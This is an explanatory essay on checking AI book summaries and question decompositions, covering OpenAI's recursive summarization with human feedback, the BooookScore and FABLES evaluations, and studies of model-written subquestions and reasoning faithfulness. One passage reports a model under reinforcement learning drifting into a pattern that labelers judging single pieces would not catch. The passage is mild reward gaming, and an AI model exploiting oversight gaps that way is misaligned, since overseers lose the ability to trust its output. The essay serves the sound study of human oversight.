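With demonstrations, the model simply learns to imitate what the labelers wrote. Comparisons need an intermediate step, which is to train a reward model. It gives a score $r(x,y)$ to a summary $y$ of an input $x$, and the difference between two scores predicts which summary a labeler would prefer:

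$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one summary scores a point higher than the other, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers it is 73%. A two-point lead raises that chance to 88%.

Reinforcement learning then trains the summarizing model to write summaries with high scores. In the usual notation, it maximizes

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

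where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model as it was after imitation alone. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_0$. Wu and colleagues mostly set $\beta$ to 0.02, so a summary that has become ten times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$ loses about 0.05 points.

This did not stop the model from becoming, at one point, strongly biased toward opening summaries with a character's name followed by "reflects". A labeler who sees one such summary has little reason to object and would need to see dozens from different books to notice the pattern. Wu and colleagues responded by starting each round of reinforcement learning from the latest imitation-trained model.

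Comparisons were a good use of the labelers' time. In a test on leaf summaries with a smaller model, 10,000 demonstrations followed by 10,000 comparisons gave significantly better results than 20,000 demonstrations, and a comparison took about a third as long as a demonstration. Wu and colleagues thought in hindsight that they had made the leaves too large. The reward model learned less well from 600-token passages than from the short Reddit posts of an earlier project, and progress might have come much sooner with smaller leaves.

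Reinforcement learning rewarded each task separately, and no reward passed between tasks. A leaf summary might leave out a minor quarrel in the third chapter that turns out to be the motive for a murder in the last. The final summary of the book would be worse for it, but that would not lower the leaf summary's reward.

### What the labelers compared each summary with

Labelers judged every summary against its direct input. For a leaf summary, that input was a passage of the book and the earlier summaries the program supplied. For a higher-level summary, it was a set of lower-level summaries, which a model had usually written during training. Labelers did not consider the part of the book those lower-level summaries were meant to cover.

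The labelers' instructions listed three main criteria. A summary should cover the important information and leave out minor details (coverage), reflect the original passage faithfully (accuracy), and make sense on its own (coherence). Higher in the tree, labelers could also give credit for describing larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. They judged each summary by how well it used its length, so that a longer summary would not be rated higher just for saying more.

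Above the leaves, the "original passage" in the accuracy instruction is itself a summary. The labeler was therefore judging whether a new summary was faithful to the model's lower-level summaries, while a reader of the final summary wants to know whether it is faithful to the book. If a lower-level summary contains a false statement, repeating it is accurate by the labeler's standard, and correcting it would count as a mistake.

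The checks were fairly careful. The labelers were fluent in English and extensively trained, and a second labeler often reviewed the first one's work in detail. Labelers also rated the coherence of the input texts, which let them record apparent problems from lower levels, but these ratings were supplementary and did not affect the main task. As in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the labelers could not send back faulty material and get a better version.

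The checks were also not always strictly local. Labelers usually worked through a book's first leaf tasks in one sitting to save time, so they saw more of the text than the model did. Ought had a similar problem with judges who saw several steps of the same tree.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues describe an appealing alternative in which the labeler would judge each summary against the full stretch of the book it covered, using the lower summaries only as an aid. When the lower summaries were confusing or contradicted each other, the labeler could consult the book, and a model that answered questions about the text would make this easier. The rating of the final summary would then measure its quality as a summary of the book, which is what the researchers cared about. They chose the simpler design because their models could process so little text at once, and because the alternative would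 have complicated their software and made the labelers' task somewhat harder.

The lack of room is much less of an obstacle now. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tried something similar without labelers. It gave a model sentences from the source to use while merging summaries, and the share of correct claims rose from 59.1% to 72.7% in a check of one book. OpenAI later helped labelers by showing them model-written criticisms. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), labelers who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws in summaries of short passages.

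### What the labelers' time bought

The main reason for splitting books was to save labelers' time. For a leaf, Wu and colleagues estimate 2.5 minutes to read the passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two. Labelers usually made three comparisons per passage, which spread the reading time across them. Across the whole tree, a demonstration or a set of three comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes. A whole book would have taken 13 hours or more, so the time that produced about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons of pieces would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 different books.

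This reduces the labeler time needed to collect training data, but fully checking one particular book still takes a long time. By the same estimates, a labeler who made one comparison at each of 200 leaves would spend over 8 hours reading and 5 hours comparing, before reaching any of the higher levels. That is as long as it takes to read the book and write a summary from scratch, since the leaves together contain the whole book. The method saves time because labelers check a small sample of tasks from each tree and the model generalizes to the rest.

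Someone checking a single summary can still use the tree selectively. Wu and colleagues point out that a person can trace an isolated fact in the final summary down through the levels to the original passage. With a tree like the one for *Romeo and Juliet*, this means reading a few hundred words, which is an advantage over a model that summarizes in one step without showing where the summary came from. But the person has to suspect a statement before tracing it, and can't trace something important that the summary left out.

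### Forty books, read from cover to cover

Wu and colleagues evaluated the final summaries using the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book and wrote their own summaries, then rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. When they compared model-written summaries of the same book, they agreed nearly 80% of the time about which was better.

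OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) reports that over 5% of the best model's summaries received a score of 6, which it describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% received a 5. The average model summary was still significantly worse than the average human one.

The paper's abstract instead reports that the model matched human quality for about 5% of *books*. Each model wrote three summaries per book, or 120 in total, so 5% of its summaries is about six. Those six could come from as many as six of the forty books (15%) or as few as two (5%). The share of summaries is more useful, because someone who asks the model for one summary wants to know how likely it is to be good.

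The results still give some support to local checks. Among the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, those trained with reinforcement learning did significantly better than those trained only to imitate. The labelers who supplied the comparisons had judged pieces, while the people who rated the results had read the whole books, so judgments of the pieces seem to have carried over to the whole. Wu and colleagues caution that the models trained with reinforcement learning had also received significantly more data. Their test on leaf summaries controlled for the amount of data and also favoured reinforcement learning, but it did not involve whole books.

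The model's summaries of non-fiction also tended to be rated higher than its summaries of fiction. Six of the forty books were non-fiction, and when the researchers ranked all forty by the average rating of the model summaries, these six came 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th. The training data does not explain this, since the training books were mostly fiction. Wu and colleagues call the result weak evidence that stories are harder to summarize. One plausible reason is that historians and memoirists often state the point of a passage in the passage itself, whereas novelists may deliberately hold back information needed to understand a scene.

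### Mistakes that got past the local checks

Raters scored the whole-book summaries significantly lower than the component tasks at any level. Wu and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the final summary reflects the mistakes from every level, while a local check counts only the mistakes made at one step. An overseer who saw only the local ratings would therefore have thought the system was better than it was.

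Their best example of a mistake that begins at a leaf comes from a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance with her, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler who saw only that passage might well have accepted this. Ought's judges had the same problem with short quotes.

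The local checks higher up could then make things worse. Suppose this leaf summary goes into a height-1 task, and a labeler compares two summaries of it, one that mentions the proposal and one that leaves it out. A proposal is one of the most important events in a Jane Austen novel, so a labeler who follows the instructions on coverage will prefer the summary with the false statement. The alternative from the appendix might not help either, because labelers would consult the book when something seemed confusing, and a marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* seems natural.

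A similar error appears in the demonstration for *Romeo and Juliet*, where the final summary has Romeo buying poison to kill Juliet at her grave. In the play he buys it to kill himself. He tells the poison to go with him "To Juliet's grave; for there must I use thee", which is ambiguous without having read the earlier scenes.

The most frequent and serious problem labelers reported in the book summaries was confusion between characters. The model credited one person with another's actions, got relationships wrong, and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or of the author. Pronouns and long dialogues made this worse, and joining summaries together probably did too.

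One of the published samples is a summary of *In an Instant*, a novel whose narrator, Finn, dies in a car crash and watches over the survivors as a ghost. The model's summary never mentions Finn. It says the crash kills Mo, who is Finn's friend and survives according to the human-written summary, but it later describes Mo at a wedding, noticing her mother standing alone. It also says that Finn's brother Oz is the brother of Vance, who is Finn's sister's boyfriend. The first-person narration may have contributed to these errors, since a narrator has little reason to use her own name in any given 450 words. Readers gave this summary 2 out of 7, and 1.5 for accuracy.

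A summary in which a dead character attends a wedding contradicts itself, so a careful labeler could have objected to it without the book. Other errors are harder to see. In the model's summary of *Dear Edward*, the only survivor of a plane crash receives a letter from a man named Mark, who says he has left the survivor $7.3 million in his will. According to the human-written summary, Mark was a passenger on the plane, and his brother gave the survivor the money. The model's version is coherent, and nothing in it suggests an error. Readers who knew the book rated the summary 6 overall and 6 for accuracy, so even they were evidently willing to overlook the mistake.

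A summary can leave out something essential even if neither the model nor any labeler makes a mistake. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details, scattered through a book, that imply a growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to include in a summary of its own chapter, but together they form one of the book's main themes.

In this example, the labelers' instructions favor summaries that leave out the theme. A cold glance in a 600-token passage is a small detail, and the instructions generally penalize small details. A labeler should therefore prefer a leaf summary without the glance to one with it, and training on this preference teaches the model to omit such details everywhere. By the time the model writes the final summary, its input no longer contains the theme. Each leaf summary is a good summary of its passage, but together they don't establish what the book is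 about. This makes the split inadequate, and checking the summaries more carefully would not fix it. Clues in mystery novels have the same problem, since they are supposed to look unimportant until the end.

Partly for this reason, the final summaries often read like a list of events. Labelers found that the model rarely described a character's state of mind or the point of a long chain of events, and that it focused too much on the earlier part of a book. It also had trouble with flashbacks and scene changes. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

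With famous books, the model's prior knowledge could hide some of these problems. When Wu and colleagues renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, although Voldemort was one of the renamed characters. Knowledge of the plot can supply context that the leaf lacks, which makes the split look better than it is. This is a good reason to test on new books, but even those did not fully prevent the problem. One of the forty was a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, and a labeler noticed that the model had added characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel.

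Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn how to split the task instead of relying on a fixed algorithm. They think this might alleviate some of the problems but acknowledge that it might not resolve them all. It would help with the dance, because a model that could ask what was going on in the scene would quickly get the right answer. It is much less clear what question would recover a theme that nobody yet suspected was there.

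### Little gain from training on the upper levels

Wu and colleagues trained on the tree in stages. A model's summaries at one level are the inputs for the next, so poor leaf summaries would have made the higher tasks useless and wasted the labelers' time. They began with the leaves in the opening section of each book, then added the first height-1 task, which combines the summaries of those 10 to 13 leaves. They moved on to tasks from the full tree only when the results looked good enough.

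The models trained only on the opening section summarized whole books about as well as the models trained on the full tree. That section covers some 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, around 5% of an average book, and contains a single composition task. A model that had learned to join leaf summaries could evidently also join the summaries at heights 2 and 3. But since the labelers could have taught the model most of what it demonstrably learned using the opening section alone, the experiment provides little evidence that human checks at those heights were worth having.

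Poor inputs may be part of the explanation. Labelers agreed with each other less often when they judged the input summaries to be less coherent, and the input summaries got worse higher in the tree. Two summaries are hard to compare when the text they summarize is confused. So the comparisons were noisiest near the top, where the reward model had to learn what a good book summary looks like. Wu and colleagues suspect that they moved on to the higher tasks too early.

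The researchers also offer other explanations. They had not tuned the settings of the largest models because of the computing cost. Their sampling method may also have been poor, since only about a third of the tasks in full-tree reinforcement learning were leaves, compared with roughly nine-tenths when the model summarizes a real book. The best full-tree model did better on higher tasks than the best model trained on the opening section, but worse on lower ones, and the two effects seem to have cancelled out. This suggests that the checks at the top did teach the model something, but made it worse at the lower tasks.

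None of this explains why the last full-tree model, which had the most data, was noticeably worse than the one before it, with lower ratings at every height. Wu and colleagues had no good hypothesis and could not rule out a bug in the training code or bad luck in a single run. Before the test on forty books, they had noticed the decline and decided to use the earlier model for their other results. With so few runs of the largest model, the lack of improvement is weak evidence about human checks in general, though it is the only evidence this experiment gives about checks at the upper levels.

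### Giving every summary the question

Wu and colleagues also tested whether a separate model could use the summaries to answer questions from NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about books and film scripts. The model did better with the summaries from one level below the top than with the final summary, presumably because the last round of summarizing removed some of the answers.

The researchers then tried adding the question to every task in the tree. The program cut the text as before, but each time the model summarized something, it was also instructed to answer the question from the text it was given, or to summarize whatever was relevant if the answer was not there. The researchers checked a sample of 100 questions themselves. The ordinary final summaries clearly contained the answer to 10 of them, and another 12 were partly answerable or possible to infer. With the question at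 every level, these figures were 29 and 8.

Dividing the text in the same way was thus more useful when the model was told what the pieces were for. A person who summarizes a passage without knowing why has to guess what will matter later, and usually keeps the main events. Someone who knows that the question is about a character's childhood home can keep the one sentence that mentions it. This helps answer a specific question someone has already thought of, but it would not reveal an unsuspected theme.

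The size of the gain is uncertain. Many of the NarrativeQA texts seemed not to match their questions, which would lower both scores. More importantly, GPT-3 had answered NarrativeQA questions extremely well when Wu and colleagues gave it no summaries, apparently from memory. The model that wrote the summaries came from the same family and was given the question at every step, so it had many chances to recall the answer, and some of the 19 extra answers may have come from memory rather than the text. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to work through the entire book again for every question. NarrativeQA has about 30 questions per text, and one set of ordinary summaries can be used for all of them.

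## Book summaries checked by people who have read the book

The people who rated OpenAI's forty book summaries had read the books, but they gave each summary a score out of 7, which is little help in finding where it went wrong. Later researchers asked checkers to mark individual mistakes. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, gave model summaries to people who had not read the books, and Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, gave them to people who had. In both studies, a program cut each book into chunks of a fixed size, and language models with no special training for the task wrote the summaries. Those models are now several generations old, so their error rates are out of date, but what a checker can catch with and without having read the book has changed much less.

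### Checkers without the book

Chang and colleagues bought 100 books from the previous year, averaging 190,000 tokens, and found no summaries of them online. GPT-4 summarized each book twice, working from chunks of about 4,000 tokens. One method merged chunk summaries level by level, as in OpenAI's tree. In the other, the model read the chunks in order, updating a single running summary after each one and compressing it when it grew too long. A running summary gives the model some knowledge of the early chapters when it reaches the late ones, which OpenAI's leaves often lacked.

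Four proofreaders read the 200 summaries, highlighted every confusing passage and wrote a question about each. They marked 353 passages in the merged summaries and 840 in the running ones.

| Problem, per 100 sentences | Merged | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Person, object or place not explained | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Event not explained | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Reason or motive missing | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 1.6 | 2.2 |
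| Repetition | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Detail irrelevant to the plot | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Grammar or wording | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The running summaries probably did worse because updating is a harder instruction to follow than merging. To update a summary, the model has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to rearrange the rest. Even so, in direct comparisons the proofreaders preferred the merged summaries by only 54% to 44%, because the running ones nearly always had more detail.

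A second proofreader, also without the book, agreed with about 80% of the marks. Nobody measured how many confusing passages the first proofreader had missed. A confusing passage is not necessarily a mistake. In one summary, "a mysterious man" introduces the hero to a movement, and the proofreader asked who he was. GPT-4 may have left out his name, or the novelist may have kept it secret.

### Checkers with the book

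Paying people to read whole novels is expensive, so Kim and colleagues recruited 14 freelancers who had already read recent books for pleasure, and bought the 26 books they named. Five models summarized each book by merging. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and a reader marked each claim as faithful, partly supported, unfaithful or impossible to verify. The readers could search the full text, and checking a book's five summaries took about 11 hours.

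The experiment therefore contains a model-proposed split of the checking work, which was good by the usual standard. All 100 claims the researchers sampled matched the summaries they came from. In 20 summaries, the claims left out about 4% of the sentences, mostly generic remarks. But claims drawn from a summary cannot include anything the summary omits, so even correct verdicts on every claim would not show whether the summary was good. Kim and colleagues also asked for a general comment on each summary, and the summaries' omissions came up in those comments.

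| Model | Tokens per chunk | Claims faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 13% | 11% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 17% | 11% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 12% | 8% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 52% |

Only four or five summaries (the paper gives both numbers) had no claim that a reader objected to.

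The readers' judgments were imperfect. On two of the books, a second reader judged 115 of the same claims and agreed on 91% of them. The 9% disagreement is about as large as Claude 3 Opus's total share of doubtful claims. Readers may also miss errors. *STORYSUMM* (2024), which studied summaries of much shorter stories, reports that freelancers using one detailed checking procedure found only two thirds of the errors that the researchers found by combining several procedures. So the true error rates in Kim and colleagues' summaries could well be higher than those in the table.

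### What the summary alone does not reveal

Chang and colleagues give an example from *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of one family. GPT-4's summary was right about the parents of a character called Hari in one place and wrong in another. A careful proofreader could notice the contradiction but not tell which version was true. Claude 2's summary named the wrong woman as his mother, and someone who hadn't read the book would have no reason to doubt it.

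Errors like Claude 2's seem to be much more common than visible contradictions. GPT-4's merged summaries contained about one such contradiction per hundred sentences, while Kim and colleagues' readers rejected about five per hundred of its claims outright and found another sixteen only partly supported. The comparison is rough, because the books and chunk sizes differed and a sentence can contain several claims. Still, most of the false claims evidently did not contradict the rest of the summary.

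The two studies also use "omission" for different things. The proofreaders could object when a summary mentioned something without explaining it, while the readers could object when something was missing altogether. For each model, the readers found that between a third and two thirds of the summaries lacked key events. A model can avoid the proofreaders' objection by not mentioning the thing at all. Claude 2 skipped the entire story of the first generation in *A History of Burning* when it received the book in chunks of 88,000 tokens. Across all the books, summaries made with chunks of this size had coherence scores within a point of the best in the study.

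Someone who hasn't read the book can't detect wrong emphasis either, because they don't know how much happens in each part. Readers complained that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries dwelt on the ending at the expense of the beginning.

A false claim can be hard to refute even with the book. Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by the reasoning needed to reject them. About 37% contradicted something the book states directly, but half required an inference from indirect evidence. In one summary, a character's father pressures him to join the family business. No sentence in the book directly contradicts this, but the father bribes people to get the son his dream job. In another summary, a mother confronts the woman who stole her daughter's manuscript. The confrontation never happens, so a checker has no passage to quote and has to know the whole book to be sure the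 claim is false.

Some errors occurred because the program that split the books into chunks left in the acknowledgments and author biographies, which sometimes filled most of the last chunk. One summary described a novel as exploring the digital age, apparently because the author's social media accounts appear on the final pages. The reader pointed out that the story isn't set in the modern world. For two books, Claude 3 Opus declined to merge its summaries because the pieces did not form a logical story. Kim and colleagues lost both summaries but considered this better than an invented plot.

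### Whether a model could replace the checkers

GPT-4 judged coherence about as well as the proofreaders. Chang and colleagues gave it definitions and examples of the eight problems and asked about one sentence at a time. Proofreaders agreed with 78% of its marks, compared with 80% of the marks made by people. In merged summaries, GPT-4 found no problem in 91% of sentences, and the proofreaders found none in 89%. GPT-4 is good enough at this to compare methods of summarizing, but like the proofreaders, it misses problems that can only be found by reading the book.

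Replacing the readers with models was much harder. Kim and colleagues tested model checkers on 723 claims from seven books. Readers had marked 69 of these claims unfaithful and the rest faithful. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Checker | Evidence it received | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.305 | 0.167 |
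| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotes chosen by the readers | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found by keyword search | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whole book | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 0.955 | 0.582 |

The high scores for faithful claims mean very little. A checker that called every claim faithful would have a precision of 654/723 and a recall of 1, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.905 \times 1}{0.905 + 1} \approx 0.95.$$

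The column for unfaithful claims is the useful one. A checker would score roughly 0.58 if it caught 58% of the unfaithful claims and 42% of the claims it flagged were actually faithful.

The row with the readers' quotes is relevant to Ought's claim trees, where judges also saw short quotes chosen by somebody who knew the source. Here the people choosing the quotes were trying to be helpful, yet GPT-4 Turbo still did far worse with the quotes than with the whole book. Kim and colleagues note that a quote often says "he" or "she" without making clear who is meant, and that some claims about theme or style depend on the entire book.

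Newer models do better, though on a different test. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a summary of a long stretch of a novel contained errors. Half of the 600 summaries did, and in many of those a model had inserted the errors deliberately. On texts of about 100,000 tokens, where guessing would score 50%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67%, GPT-5.2 74% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 83%. DeepSeek still missed about one faulty summary in six and wrongly flagged about one sound summary in six. Only 100 of the summaries covered texts of this length, so its 95% interval runs from 75% to 90%. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones models make naturally. Stronger models now exist.

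The researchers also tried splitting the check itself. A program cut each summary into short segments, matched them with passages from the novel and combined the verdicts by the same weakest-link rule that Ought used. At 100,000 tokens, this lowered the older DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 67% to 50%, no better than guessing, and left GPT-5.2's almost unchanged at 75%. *LongNovel* attributes the difference to DeepSeek-V3's higher error rate on each small judgment.

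### Merging compared with reading the whole book at once

Researchers still split books to summarize them, although it is unclear whether this improves the summaries current models write. *BookAsSumQA* (2025), for example, used both merged and running summaries for books too long for the model.

Kim and colleagues' results don't show whether chunk size affects faithfulness, because the models with large chunks were also different models. Claude 3 Opus often received the entire book at once and was the most faithful, but it may just have been a better summarizer. The two most similar models, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, had the same share of faithful claims with chunks of 2,048 and 100,000 tokens, respectively.

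Ou and Lapata had Llama 3.1 summarize both by reading the text in one go and by plain merging. In their manual check of one book, 60.0% of the claims were correct when the model read the text in one go, compared with 59.1% for merging. Each summary had a few dozen claims, so that gap is smaller than one claim. Merging produced more claims that contradicted the book (27% against 20%) and fewer that had no basis in it (14% against 20%).

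They scored summaries of all 194 of their recent books with an automatic measure of how well the facts in a summary overlap with those in an expert's plot summary. Merging scored 42 out of 100 and reading in one go scored 35. The comparison was somewhat unfair to reading in one go, because the books averaged 133,000 tokens and the program cut off any text beyond the model's limit of 128,000, which removed the endings of many books.

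The evidence on more recent models shows how much of a book their summaries cover, but not whether the summaries are accurate. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 older novels with Wikipedia's plot summaries, using another model to match each sentence to the chapters it described. On average, Wikipedia's summaries skipped 22% of chapters, Gemini 3.1 Pro's skipped 24%, GPT 5.4's skipped 17%, and the smallest models' skipped over 40%. The models' averages include summaries written from the title alone, which skipped more chapters, so the models probably skip fewer than these figures suggest when given the text.

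Summaries by newer models still lean toward the end of the book. On average, a sentence in a GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro summary described a point 57% of the way through the novel, compared with 54% for Wikipedia, and the summaries leaned further toward the end when the models had the full text. The difference of three percentage points is small, and Wikipedia's editors may not have the balance right. But the results suggest that giving a model the whole book doesn't by itself fix the problem that Kim and colleagues' readers noticed.

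When summarizing an old novel, a model can also draw on its memory of the book. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that models wrote from the text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. The judges, mostly models, usually preferred the summaries written from the text, but they often preferred the ones written from memory for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others.

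Nobody appears to have published the obvious follow-up, in which people who have read a good number of new books check a current model's summaries of them made both ways. Ou and Lapata considered it too expensive to hire several people to read and check long texts, but Kim and colleagues collected all their annotations for $5,200 by recruiting people who had already read the books.

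## Subquestions written by models and how often they suffice

A program can split a novel into chunks without understanding it, but splitting a question requires working out which smaller questions would settle it. Researchers now mostly leave this to a language model. In the usual experiment, models write the subquestions, answer them and combine the answers, and researchers score only the final answer against a known one. A system can score well this way even with bad subquestions, and few researchers have asked people whether the subquestions were adequate.

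### Five ways to get a split wrong

Suppose a theatre burns down. It reopens for concerts in 1867 and for opera in 1875, when the company performs Rossini's *Otello*. Someone asks whether the composer of the opera that reopened the theatre lived to see the performance. Rossini died in 1868, so he did not. These four subquestions would settle the matter:

1. Which opera did the company perform when the theatre reopened?
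2. Who composed the version that it performed?
3. When did that composer die?
4. When did that performance take place?

A model could go wrong in several ways.

| Fault | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A needed question is missing | Nobody asks when the performance took place | Rossini's death in 1868 could have come before it or after it |
| A question assumes the answer | "What did Rossini think of the performance?" | Someone finds his opinion of another production and concludes that he was there |
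| The parts depend on each other in a way the split ignores | "When did the theatre reopen?" and "Which opera reopened it?", sent to different people | One truthfully answers 1867, the other truthfully answers *Otello*, and Rossini seems to have been alive |
| A part is as hard as the whole | "Was the composer still alive that night?" | Whoever answers has to do all the work |
| The wording loses context | "Who composed *Otello*?" | Someone answers Verdi, who wrote a more famous *Otello* and died in 1901 |

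Checking each subquestion and its answer separately would miss some of these faults. "Who composed *Otello*?" is a clear question and Verdi is a reasonable answer, so a checker has to compare the subquestion with the original question to find the problem. The missing date is easier to notice because nobody can finish the comparison without it. That is partly luck, since in the example of the two boilers the sums could be completed even though nobody had asked about fuel.

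Models also write unnecessary subquestions, and *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* lists both irrelevant and skipped steps as common faults. An unnecessary subquestion usually just wastes time, but it can do harm under a weakest-link rule like Ought's. The same faults can occur when a model splits a program into functions or writes a plan for an agent.

### Better answers from flawed subquestions

Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, trained a model to split questions without showing it any correct splits. They used HotpotQA, a collection of questions, such as which of two people is older, that each need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs.

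To create training material, a program chose two simple questions for each hard one from a pool of about 10 million, most of them taken from the web. It represented each question as a vector of length one, so that the product of two vectors measured how similar the questions were. For a hard question $q$, it looked for the pair $s_1, s_2$ with the highest value of

$$q \cdot s_1 + q \cdot s_2 - s_1 \cdot s_2.$$

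If both simple questions have a similarity of 0.7 to the hard one and 0.3 to each other, the pair scores 1.1. Two near-copies with a similarity of 0.8 to the hard question and 0.95 to each other score 0.65. The formula therefore favours pairs that resemble the hard question but not each other. It does not measure whether answering the pair would settle the hard question.

Many of these pairs were poor matches, so Perez and colleagues borrowed a machine translation method for languages that lack parallel texts. The model turned a pair of simple questions into a hard question and learned to recover the pair from it, then did the same in the other direction. After training, it wrote two subquestions for each HotpotQA question. A second model answered them and a third gave the final answer, and no person checked any step.

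The score was again F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100 and based on the words that the given answer shares with the correct one. It rose from 77.0 without subquestions to 80.1 with them, and by 10 and 11 points on two harder versions of the test. Perez and colleagues then varied what the third model received in addition to the original question and the Wikipedia paragraphs:

| Extra material for the final model | F1 |
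|---|---|
| None | 77.0 |
| Subquestions without answers | 76.9 |
| Subquestions with random answers | 76.9 |
| Subquestions with the sentences that answered them | 80.1 |
| Only the sentences that answered them | 80.2 |
| Randomly chosen simple questions with answers | 78.4 |

The final model did just as well when it never saw the subquestions, and even random questions produced almost half of the gain. The random questions were probably still somewhat related to the original, since the program replaced names in retrieved questions with names from the original where it could. The subquestions seem to have worked mainly as search queries for finding useful sentences in the paragraphs, which is also how Perez and colleagues explain the improvement. A subquestion can help in this way even if it isn't part of an adequate decomposition.

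A direct measure of the wording supports the same conclusion. A classifier judged 60.9% of the model's subquestions to be well-formed, compared with 32.6% for an older method that used human-written splits and hand-coded rules. The older method's F1 was 79.8, nearly the same as the model's, even though its subquestions were well-formed about half as often.

The published examples include two of the faults from the theatre. To find out whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson is older, the model asked when Terry Richardson was born and got the birth date of an English footballer born in 1999. The question was presumably about the photographer of that name, who is older than Morton, but the system answered Morton. Another question was about the sales of one Roald Dahl story. The model asked for the story's name and, separately, "How many copies of Roald Dahl's?", so the system reported the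 sales of all his books. In a third example, the model garbled a subquestion, asking where "Coldplay and Coldplay" are from, but this did no harm.

### Answers that depend on the subquestions

By 2023, a model could write subquestions after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In the Anthropic paper *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the subquestions and sub-answers a person reads determine the model's final answer. If the model would have given the same answer regardless, checking them achieves little.

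In the method they call factored decomposition, one model did all the work:

1. It listed subquestions, some of which referred to the answers of others.
2. It answered those that needed no earlier answer, each in a separate session that contained only that subquestion.
3. It put the answers into the remaining subquestions, revised the list and repeated the second step until it had enough information.
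4. It answered the original question using the collected subquestions and answers.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and with an intermediate method in which the model wrote subquestions and answered them one after another in a single session. The model had the same base as Claude 1.3, and the test had 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. Nobody checked the model's decompositions, but people influenced them through the prompt, which contained 14 worked examples, some of which the researchers had corrected by hand.

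In one test, the researchers had the model insert a mistake into one step and continue from there, then counted how often the final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer in the question.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples but no reasoning | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
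| Subquestions in one session | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

With factored decomposition, the final answer depended much more on the steps. A wrong suggestion also did less damage, since the sessions that answered the subquestions didn't contain it. The remaining loss of 9.2 points may come from the sessions that wrote the subquestions and combined the answers, because those did contain the suggestion. Splitting the work into separate sessions also lowered accuracy. On elementary science questions, one of the four collections, it did worse than answering with no reasoning (85.7% against 88.0%), but on the HotpotQA questions, which have clearer steps, it did better (83.0% against 77.0%).

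An answer can depend heavily on the steps even when they are inadequate. If a model's subquestions covered only the boilers' purchase and installation costs, its answer could follow exactly from the sub-answers and still leave out the cost of fuel.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe the subquestions as "generally sensible" but do not report how often they were. They mention that the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original context, or repeated one that was unanswerable. Occasionally the sub-answers supported more than one answer choice. The model could still pick the correct one, but a person relying on the sub-answers alone could not have said why it was correct.

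### Splits that people designed and repaired

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought later used task decomposition to improve Elicit, its research assistant. Ought's developers designed the decompositions, leaving only occasional choices to the model, which carried out the steps. The developers checked those steps and always had the correct answers available, so they were not weaker overseers.

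The first task was to determine from a medical trial report whether the trial used a placebo and what it was. The second was to name the experiments and participant groups and say how well each group kept to its treatment. The third was to answer questions about papers on language processing. The first version of the program selected the most relevant paragraph and then answered from it. The developers ran it on papers with known answers and examined each failure in ICE, a tool they had built to display the input and output of every step. They looked for the step that had failed, changed it, and ran the program again.

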